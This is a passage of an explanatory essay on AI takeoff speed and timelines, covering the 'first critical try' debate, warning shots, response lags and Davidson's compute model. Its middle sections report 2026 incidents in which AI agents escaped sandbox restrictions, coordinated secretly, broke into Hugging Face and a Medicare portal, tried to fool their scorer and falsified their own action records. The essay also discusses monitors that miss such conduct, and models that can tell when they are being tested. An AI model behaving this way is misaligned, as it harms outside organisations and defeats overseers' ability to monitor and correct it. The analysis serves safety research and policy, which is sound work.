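Trial and error can fix only the faults that appear while failure is still survivable. Shlegeris argues that takeoff speed affects which faults those will be. In a slow takeoff, powerful systems are already important to the economy before AGI exists, and many alignment problems show up in them first. For example, a coding assistant that fakes its test results annoys paying customers, so its developer has a commercial reason to find out why. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, and Shlegeris expects people who are already worried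 about catastrophe to do most of the alignment research.

He concludes that safety researchers should choose different work depending on takeoff speed. If takeoff is fast, they have to solve the technical problems themselves. If it is slow, far more people in industry will eventually work on the same problems, so researchers today do the most good by predicting which problems industry will neglect. In a later comment he wrote that safety researchers often do much worse work because they don't think about this.

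His argument requires early faults to be visible, but developers may train systems in ways that hide them. If users complain only about mistakes they notice, training against those complaints removes the noticeable mistakes and may leave the others in place, or teach the system to conceal its mistakes. Systems could then appear to behave well for years during a slow takeoff. The fixes may also be too narrow to help later. A company might make a self-driving car safe by correcting a thousand separate errors and learn almost nothing about how to keep an AGI honest.

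Extra time could be useful despite both objections. Researchers could spend it looking for concealed faults, and some would probably be discovered by accident. But the benefit depends on how closely problems in weak systems resemble those in strong ones, and a longer takeoff doesn't by itself make the resemblance closer.

### Risks that a slow takeoff adds

A slow takeoff gives more competitors time to catch up. A company that is a year behind when AGI arrives has little chance of building superintelligence first in a six-month takeoff, but in a three-year takeoff it might overtake the leader. If each developer has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one developer and about 23% with five:

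1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The chances would not really be independent, since developers copy one another's methods, and some might help contain another's mistake. Still, more developers mean more places where something can go wrong, including companies that care less about safety than the current leaders.

Competition also pressures developers to release systems early. If rivals sell similar products, a company that spends four months correcting a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't. The extra time in a slower takeoff helps only if companies use it for testing and correction. A three-year takeoff has room for nine four-month rounds of this work, but a developer that skips two out of every three completes only three, as many as it could fit into a single year.

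A longer takeoff also gives businesses and armies more time to become dependent on AI that is not yet superintelligent. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Shlegeris writes that such systems pose substantial risks, and that people might hand over control to them deliberately or accidentally. A war or other crisis is also more likely to occur during a longer period of dependence, and Carlsmith suggests that this could give many AI systems an incentive to seize power at the same time.

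Whether a slow takeoff is safer depends partly on why someone expects things to go wrong. If the main danger is a technical fault that nobody had time to find, a slow takeoff is clearly better. Someone who expects companies to ignore known faults under competitive pressure has less reason to prefer one. They might think it safest for AGI to arrive late, after decades of research, and for takeoff then to be too fast for many rivals to join. That combination gives up most of the chance to learn from AGI-level systems, so it makes sense only if the earlier research is enough.

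### The first critical try

Some causes of misalignment risk are present no matter when AGI arrives or how long takeoff lasts. For example, developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their values line by line, so they may not know what a system has learned to pursue.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known argument of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and explain it further in the book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. "After" begins when AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can survive failed tests only Before, but their methods have to work After. The first system that could take over is therefore the first critical try, and if it is misaligned, people may not survive to try again.

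They compare the problem to deciding whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator. You could make him the pretend dictator of a town and see how he behaves, but he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out. You would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do in command of an army. Likewise, an AI that can't take over may behave well because it has no better option, and behave differently once it can take over.

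Developers might try to get around this by convincing a weak system that it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the developers would then be testing an AI stupid enough to fall for the trick. Researchers could also try to read an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with real power, but they would be relying on a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they couldn't fully test that theory beforehand.

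A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post separates this problem from takeoff speed with an analogy in which an asteroid is heading for Earth. If people can send rockets to push it off course, they get more attempts by working faster or having more warning. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they won't know whether it works until the asteroid hits it, even if they build it decades early. Yudkowsky and Soares think that aligning superintelligence is like building the shield.

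Yudkowsky's post also describes how an attempted fix can make further fixes impossible. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. People might similarly plan to retrain a superintelligence if it misbehaved, but a misaligned one could stop them.

### Whether gradual progress narrows the gap

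Everyone gets some things right on the first attempt. Carlsmith notes that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. Engineers also succeeded at the first moon landing, after learning what they could from safer tests. Carlsmith grants that developers will probably face some kind of critical try if AI development continues. Most of the disagreement is about whether they can learn enough from weaker systems to pass it.

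In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. An alignment researcher discussing the piece uses this point to answer the example of Bob. The researcher says there will be many generations of Bobs, doing the work of an intern, then a senior employee, then perhaps a mayor or provincial governor. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects visible, increasingly serious failures. People might still ignore those failures, in which case they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

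If this is right, a slower takeoff reduces the danger from the first critical try. The gap between the last system that can't take over and the first that can would be small, and developers would have seen how their methods performed as systems approached it. Another participant compares crossing the gap to shipping a machine from America to Australia, where conditions are different but the machine usually still works.

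Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders respond that small steps still lead to a situation nobody has tested. A patient AI might recognise that an attempt with a 10% chance of success is foolish and wait until success is almost certain, so it would have no failed attempts to hide. Past safeguards have also failed under much milder changes. The book describes how companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but users in 2024 could get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

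In *More Was Possible* (2025), the editor and writer Clara Collier argues that the case for near-certain doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs a fast takeoff, though she reports that Yudkowsky denies his arguments depend on one. In the book's fictional scenario, a company sets an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable forms a plan to escape. Collier thinks people will get more than one chance to get alignment right if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. She later clarified, in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that gradual progress gives people a good chance of survival but doesn't guarantee it.

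Collier also questions how soon AI would reach the After period. Taking over the world might require new biological technology, for instance, and biologists have told her that developing it would take many slow real-world experiments. In that case, AI could surpass human experts long before it could defeat humanity. This would give developers many more chances to test their methods on very capable systems, although the final test would still come only when AI gained that ability.

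Shlegeris accepts that everyone would probably die if someone built superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. But he expects that before superintelligence arrives, AI will be far more powerful than it is today, and researchers will have much more experience with AI doing harmful things they didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that these differences won't change the outcome, and he thinks their book hardly defends that claim. Lawfare also lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open.

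Yudkowsky argues that experiments on weaker AI may not teach people enough, just as the great deal NASA had learned from earlier missions didn't stop it from losing the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. He doesn't claim that the experiments are worthless, so the dispute is about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will apply to the first system that can take over. A longer takeoff probably increases that amount, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

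A pause at AGI level would be the most favourable version of a slow takeoff. One reader of Yudkowsky's post favours stopping at about that level because people could recover and learn from a mistake, even if it created something like an intelligent computer virus or a new criminal organisation. Some of Yudkowsky's critics understand him to think that even ten years of help from AGI would not be enough to align superintelligence. On a more moderate reading, he thinks the pause would noticeably improve the odds but would still bet on failure. One reason is that researchers might not do the work needed to keep AGI under control for that long, and another is that the remaining problems might require philosophical insight that AI could only partly supply. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.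 A ten-year pause would provide a tenth of that time, and researchers could not try again after a successful takeover.

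## Do short timelines rule out warning shots?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. Expecting AGI within a few years doesn't by itself imply that events will move too quickly for warning shots to occur. A short timeline is only a claim about when AGI will arrive, which leaves open whether weaker systems will cause visible trouble first and, if they do, how long people will have to respond.

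### When a warning comes early enough

Let W be the time from a warning to the point when AI could cause a catastrophe. Let L be the response lag, the time from the warning until a countermeasure takes effect. The warning can help only if:

W > L

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee safety, since people may choose the wrong countermeasure. But if L is longer than W, even the right one comes too late. L includes the time it takes to notice the incident, tell the people who can act, agree with them on a response and carry it out.

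Takeoff speed largely determines W, the time between an alarming incident and AI becoming able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose AI gains that ability when it reaches superintelligence, and the first AGI causes an alarming incident on the day it arrives. W is then the length of the takeoff, which might be six months or ten years. If the incident happens nine months before AGI, W is nine months longer. An early AGI date can shorten that extra period, but W is still at least as long as the takeoff if the incident comes no later than AGI.

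L depends partly on what people have set up before the warning. Suppose one government needs two years to pass a law, hire inspectors and start inspecting, while another already has an agency that can order a shutdown within two months. Fifteen months' warning would be enough for the second government but not the first. If AGI arrives soon, fewer governments will have had time to set up such an agency. The arrival date therefore affects the condition mainly through L, and takeoff speed affects it mainly through W.

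Short timelines rule out warning shots only if AI also goes from harmless to uncontrollable without any visible incident in between. That is an assumption about takeoff, or about how well AI systems hide their faults, and events in 2026 have already shown that a short timeline doesn't imply it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, without some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board and searched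 other companies' systems for ways to pass their tests. Over several days they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

Three outside researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one for the safety research group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused.

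The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them far too long for a person to read in full. They relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and they warn that this AI was often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their findings, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note saying so.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The agents were trying to pass their tests, many of which were impossible, and nobody has reported any attempt to take power. But they escaped their restrictions, coordinated with one another and attacked another company without human direction.

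People therefore had at least one warning by the end of July 2026. If AGI arrived in January 2027, less than six months after the intrusion, they might not have time to do much in response, but the warning would still have happened. The claim that AI is coming too soon for any warning shots is false for every arrival date after July 2026.

### Incidents that nobody noticed at the time

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest cases were in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside contractor's setup had left them connected. In one case,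 a model uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library's security software removed it.

Anthropic found the three cases within two days of starting its review, which covered about 141,000 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic missed a fourth case, from January, until August, when it was gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity.

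In another incident, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. It used a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff didn't look at the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

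Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay in reporting it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

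The Medicare breach and at least two of Anthropic's cases happened before the Hugging Face intrusion in July, but nobody could act on them until they were found. Both companies found them because the intrusion prompted them to search their records, so one warning revealed several others. There were probably more to find. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

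### How long the responses took

The times below run from the incident itself, so they include any period in which nobody knew about it.

| Incident | Developer discovers it | Others learn of it | Company pause | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days to an alert; 9 days to connect it with Hugging Face | 10 days to OpenAI's disclosure | First tests stopped after 8 days; training pause announced after 38 days | No new federal law after nearly five months |
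| Earliest of Anthropic's three July disclosures, April | About three months | Three to four months | Tests stopped on 23 July, the day the review began | No new federal law by early December |
| Anthropic's fourth case, January | About seven months | More than seven months | Anthropic had already paused tests in July | No new federal law by early December |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | At most 54 days | 83 days to the agency; 97 days to the public | OpenAI had some training on hold in August because of the July intrusion | Australian bill expected in 2027 |

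The companies could pause their own work quickly. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of its alert. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a wider pause on 18 August, covering reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI said that month that much of its work on Astra, its next major model, would remain paused until it met stricter security requirements.

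Anthropic's pauses were similar. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to its cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning. By 31 August the company had added safeguards and resumed the tests and most of the training. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. None of these pauses bound competitors, which is one reason some people want the whole industry to slow down together.

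Legislators also reacted quickly but have not yet changed the law. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down dangerous systems (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The bill was still in committee on 26 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). If it became law on 31 December and the department met the bill's 90-day deadline for writing rules, the rules would be ready more than eight months after the disclosure.

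The bill might not apply to a repeat of the July intrusion. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The intrusion began in a structured test, and OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible.

Rules can take a long time to have an effect, even after legislators have agreed on them. New York finalised its RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced AI models, in spring 2026, but it takes effect in January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't begin until 2028. Work on both laws started before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so neither is a response to it.

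The next table compares some of these lags with takeoffs of different lengths. Each percentage is the share of the takeoff that would pass before the response.

| Response | Lag | Six-month takeoff | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion | 10 days | 5% | 1% | Under 1% |
| OpenAI announces its training pause | 38 days | 21% | 3% | 1% |
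| The public learns of the Medicare breach | 97 days | 53% | 9% | 3% |
| RAISE Act, from final text to taking effect | About 9 months | Too late | 25% | 8% |
| SB 315, from signature to first audits | At least 17 months | Too late | 47% | 14% |

In a six-month takeoff, companies could still stop their own work in time, but an incident like the Medicare breach would stay secret for more than half of it. A new law on either state's schedule would take effect after superintelligence had arrived. A three-year takeoff leaves room for one law. If legislators needed a year to pass it and auditors needed another seventeen months to begin, seven months of takeoff would remain. In a ten-year takeoff, legislators could go through that process four times and correct a law that didn't work. This assumes that the warning comes at the start of takeoff and that AI becomes dangerous only at the end. If AI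 could cause a catastrophe halfway through, people would have half as long to respond.

The lags could also shorten. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says the monitoring it has deployed since the Hugging Face break-in would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. A more frightening incident might also make legislators act faster. But monitoring is much easier to speed up than an election or a court case, so preparation matters most for public responses.

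Later news gives little reason to expect fast federal action. After the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted a push for rules on the most advanced models, but said divided government made their timing uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own authority, and suggests that states may move faster. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

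We also can't tell from the incidents how long takeoff will last. AI agents caused a series of problems over several months of 2026, when many forecasters expected AGI within years. Takeoff could still be over within six months of AGI's arrival, in which case only the warnings before AGI would leave time to pass new laws.

### Warnings that people ignore

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July. The agents first messaged one another on 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff blocked one of the agents' methods and rebuilt the affected software, accidentally erasing the message board. The leaders of that response didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its tests, and the agents had set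 up a new board by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

The late-May warning came about six weeks before the break-in. That was enough time to act, since OpenAI later began halting its tests within a day once an alert had convinced it that something was wrong. But it lacked a reliable way for the people who saw the problem to reach those who could stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed and failed to act on several signs.

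Anthropic had a related problem in training. Its automated monitors flagged exercises that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. The company was creating exercises faster than it could check them. It responded to the wider problem by freezing changes to the exercises for about a month in April, during which it found faults in more than 10% of them. Some faulty exercises still got through, and Anthropic suspects they contributed to its incidents.

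A developer can also keep a warning shot secret. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about the swarm for weeks. Until they heard about the incident, other companies couldn't check their systems for a similar problem, and legislators couldn't respond.

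Even a public warning may seem too small to matter. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister calls the impact of the breach "relatively minor". That was a fair description of the damage, but a warning shot always does far less damage than the catastrophe it warns of, so anyone who judges it only by the harm it causes will underrate it. A series of incidents without lasting harm could also make the next one seem routine.

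A proposed law could have the same weakness. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that there was a foreseeable danger of the model soon doing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or gravely hurting more than 50 people. None of the incidents that companies had recently disclosed did that much harm, so officials would have to argue that a small incident showed a much larger danger was close. However, the draft would shorten other parts of the response lag by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours and developers to report major incidents.

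The public paid attention to AI in 2026. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their effect on electricity and water supplies. The result doesn't show how many voters were worried about agents escaping human control.

### Warnings that people misread

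A quick response can fail if it addresses the wrong cause. Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious program, had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model carried on in much the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

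Closing the internet connection and writing clearer instructions might be enough if the cause was a misunderstanding, but if the model disregards evidence that it is doing harm, developers also have to change how they train it. Anthropic has worked on both, but a developer that looked no further than the July explanation would not have fixed the more serious fault.

OpenAI's incident also looked different after a longer investigation. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their tests. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they were looking for a way to fool it. An agent that tries to deceive the system judging its work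 is arguably more worrying than one that looks up an answer. In a six-month takeoff, a five-week investigation would take up about a fifth of the time.

Developers may also prepare only for a repeat of the last incident. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. It has now added one to its pre-release tests, but expects that other gaps remain. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, which would make mistaken explanations easier to catch.

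### Warnings that systems hide

A misaligned AI that waited until it could take over would give no warning. No incident in 2026 clearly involved such a system, but several showed how a test or monitor could miss a dangerous one. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how misaligned its models were. Some monitors it developed afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake.

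Anthropic then built a simulated version of that incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models may be safer, but they acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the results to predict their real-world behavior. A model that could always tell when it was being tested could get a perfect score without being safe.

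The OpenAI agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small, successful alterations in about 7% of the records it checked. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but a system could use the same ability to deceive the people investigating it.

There is also evidence that today's systems often leave clear signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic found no attempts by its models to conceal what they had done. OpenAI's agents discussed their plans in messages that investigators could later read, and the company found that its monitors were very effective at recognising the behaviour in hindsight. This is encouraging, but these are only the incidents that people detected, so they are weak evidence of how many others remain hidden.

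## Why do short timelines and fast takeoff tend to go together?

A short timeline doesn't imply a fast takeoff, but learning that AGI would arrive in 2028 would still be some evidence for one. This is mainly because both depend on AGI difficulty, the amount of computing power and algorithmic progress AGI requires. If AGI is easy to build, it arrives early, and developers also need less additional computing power and algorithmic progress to get from AI that can do a good share of people's work to AI that can do all of it.

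However, if AGI is equally difficult in two possible worlds, the one with the slower takeoff tends to get it earlier, because useful weaker systems appear sooner there and speed up AGI research.

A simple model contains both relations. Suppose AGI requires as much research as people would do in N years at the present pace. At some point AI becomes useful enough to make research go s times as fast, and takeoff lasts D years from then until AGI. Developers get sD years' worth of research done during takeoff, so they must do the other N − sD years' worth beforehand. AGI therefore arrives after:

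(N − sD) + D = N − (s − 1)D years

A larger N delays AGI, while a larger D brings it forward. The table sets s at 2.5.

| How much research AGI requires | Takeoff begins | AGI arrives | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years' worth (easy) | Year 7 | Year 9 | 2 years |
| 12 years' worth (easy) | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| 30 years' worth (hard) | Year 25 | Year 27 | 2 years |
| 30 years' worth (hard) | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 years |

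At either level of difficulty, AGI arrives three years earlier with the slower takeoff. But suppose the scenarios in the first and last rows are much more likely than the other two, because takeoff is usually fast if AGI is easy to build. Then AGI probably arrives either in year 9 after a two-year takeoff or in year 24 after a four-year one, so a forecaster should associate early arrival with fast takeoff.

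If all four rows were equally likely, the association would reverse. The two-year takeoffs would end in year 18 on average, and the four-year takeoffs in year 15. Short timelines and fast takeoff therefore go together only if difficulty has a strong enough effect on the length of takeoff.

### Davidson's model

Davidson quantified both relations in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of AI algorithms. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a given system, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

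Davidson started from Cotra's 2020 forecast. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how quickly the largest training runs would grow. She treated improvements in algorithms and hardware as steady exponential trends, whereas Davidson made them depend on how much people spend on research and how much of the research AI does.

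His best guess was that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform in training. He also guessed that AI able to do 100% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. How long it takes to cross that gap depends on how quickly effective compute grows:

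fivefold growth a year: log 10,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 5.7 years  
hundredfold growth a year: log 10,000 ÷ log 100 = 2 years

Davidson thought that growth during takeoff would probably be more than fivefold a year and could be a hundredfold, partly because investors would have a strong incentive to spend more on AI. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, while companies were then spending roughly $20 billion a year on AI software research.

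The other reason was feedback from automated research. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, Davidson expected it to do 20% to 40% of those in AI research, which would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. The speedup would grow as AI took over more of the work. In his simulations, this feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The size of the gap is the hardest part to estimate. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', and a chimpanzee probably couldn't do even 20% of people's cognitive tasks. Davidson estimated that making an AI model three times as large would require about ten times as much training computation, so the gap could be far smaller than 10,000-fold. But that comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. Machines far short of AGI may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work that people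 did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture. AI might similarly do 20% of today's cognitive work long before it can do the rest.

The difficulty of AGI limits how large this gap can be. Suppose AGI needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best systems, and those systems can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% must then be less than a factor of 1,000. If AGI needs a billion times as much compute as today's best systems, the gap could be a factor of 10,000 or more, but it could also be small.

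Davidson tested how much this mattered by lowering his median training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, that change alone would bring AGI five years closer. It also made a fast takeoff more likely:

| Chance that takeoff lasts | If AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP | If AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
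| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

These are Davidson's personal probabilities from 2023, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He adjusted the model's results to allow for things it left out, and warned that new evidence could easily change his estimates. In those estimates, making AGI a hundred thousand times easier to train has a moderate effect. It raises the chance of a takeoff under a year by 15 percentage points, but a longer takeoff remains more likely than not.

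If advanced AI is hard to develop, developers may also have used up some sources of fast progress by the time takeoff begins. Much recent progress came from using a growing share of the world's computer chips to train AI, and that share can't exceed 100%. Hardware may be close to its physical limits too if takeoff begins late. Davidson thought both problems were more likely if even the 20% milestone was hard to reach.

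He then held AGI difficulty constant and changed only the gap. Making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years. For example, a takeoff that would have run from 2035 to 2040 would instead run from 2040 to 2043. The 20% milestone moves five years later because AI has to be much closer to AGI before it can do a fifth of people's work.

The simple formula above gives the same trade-off when s is 2.5, which is also the factor by which automated research shortened takeoff in Davidson's simulations. The match is only a rough check, since in his model research speeds up gradually and spending changes too. He also acknowledged that the model leaves out the cost of data and doesn't work out whether investing in AI would be profitable for companies. It assumes that they will invest faster once enough of them recognise what AI could do. If they don't invest faster, weaker systems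 will bring AGI forward by less.

In 2023, Davidson's model put AGI in 2040 under his original settings. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the model with this data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster progress is another reason early arrival and fast takeoff go together. If effective compute grows more quickly, AI reaches the 20% milestone sooner and, provided that growth continues, goes from 20% to 100% in less time.

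### What has to stay the same

The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* gives the argument for the second relation without a detailed model. It follows Christiano's definition of takeoff, but replaces "slow" and "fast" with "gradual" and "sudden" to avoid confusing takeoff speed with timelines. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems make money before AGI exists. They attract funding and talented people to the field, take over jobs so that more workers can move into AI, and help with the research. In a sudden takeoff, weaker systems do little of this, so researchers take longer to build AGI of the same difficulty.

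The post's title originally said that gradual takeoff implies shorter timelines, without mentioning difficulty. A commenter objected that one person could coherently expect a sudden takeoff next week and another a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. The post accepts this. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard to achieve may expect a gradual takeoff and a long timeline, while someone who thinks explosive growth requires little capability may expect a sudden takeoff soon.

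The same commenter thought adding "all else being equal" would not help much, because two worlds with different takeoffs will differ in many other ways. The phrase might mean that total research effort is equal, that only the human part of it is equal, or that companies decide what to fund in the same way. The choice matters because if total effort includes work by AI and is the same in both worlds, weaker systems can't bring AGI forward by adding to it.

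Another commenter argued that fixing the difficulty of AGI doesn't settle whether sudden or gradual takeoff brings it sooner. Suppose AI gets halfway to AGI in year 20 in both cases. If takeoff is sudden, AGI follows almost immediately. If it is gradual, AGI might take until year 30. Help from weaker systems could bring that forward to year 25, still five years later than in the sudden case. This result is the reverse of Davidson's because the commenter fixes the date of weaker AI and lets the remaining time vary, while Davidson fixes how hard AGI is and lets the date of weaker AI vary.

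The more useful comparison depends on what the forecaster already knows. In 2010 nobody knew when AI would first be able to write software or help with research, so it made sense to ask how that date would affect AGI's arrival. By late 2026 people have seen much of what weaker systems can do. For someone who knows how capable AI is now but not how much further it must advance to reach AGI, a larger gap means both a later arrival and a longer takeoff. The second relation therefore becomes less relevant to forecasts as AI approaches AGI.

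METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) illustrates this. METR varied each assumption in turn to see how much it changed the date when AI would do 99% of AI research and development (R&D). The date moved back most with slower automation and with steeper diminishing returns, where each software improvement takes more work than the last. Slower automation delays the milestone, rather than bringing it forward, because METR doesn't hold the milestone's difficulty fixed. If each gain in capability automates fewer tasks, AI needs more gains to reach 99%. Steeper diminishing returns would also tend to slow takeoff, since improvements would become harder to make for AI as well as for people.

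The philosopher Stefan Schubert offered what he took to be a counterexample. Suppose a sudden takeoff produces AGI tomorrow. If takeoff were gradual, AGI couldn't arrive so soon, so a gradual takeoff would mean a longer timeline. The reply was that his two cases involve different levels of difficulty, because people already know enough to build AGI in the first case but not in the second.

That reply saves the claim, but the claim then implies little about real forecasts, because nobody knows how difficult AGI is and evidence about takeoff is often evidence about difficulty too. Someone who becomes convinced that takeoff will be gradual may also conclude that AGI is harder than they thought, which could delay their forecast by more than the help from weaker systems brings it forward. Under Christiano's definition, a gradual takeoff also rules out the earliest dates unless it is already under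 way, because world output has to double over four years before it doubles in one.

Two further objections concern how weaker systems speed up research. If AI developers already have as much money and talent as they can use effectively, more investment won't bring AGI forward, although weaker systems might still make each researcher more productive. Developers may also be improving their systems so fast that they don't stop to sell the current ones. Research would then speed up without much effect on economic output, and a takeoff in which capability grew gradually could look sudden by Christiano's economic test.

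The argument also applies more directly to some parts of takeoff than others. Weaker systems can bring AGI forward only by doing something useful before AGI exists. The period before AGI is part of takeoff as Davidson defines it, but Bostrom's definition starts at human-level AI. A forecaster who wants to draw conclusions about the time from AGI to superintelligence needs a reason to think that whatever affected research before AGI will continue to affect it afterwards.

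### Date and speed in the AI Futures Model

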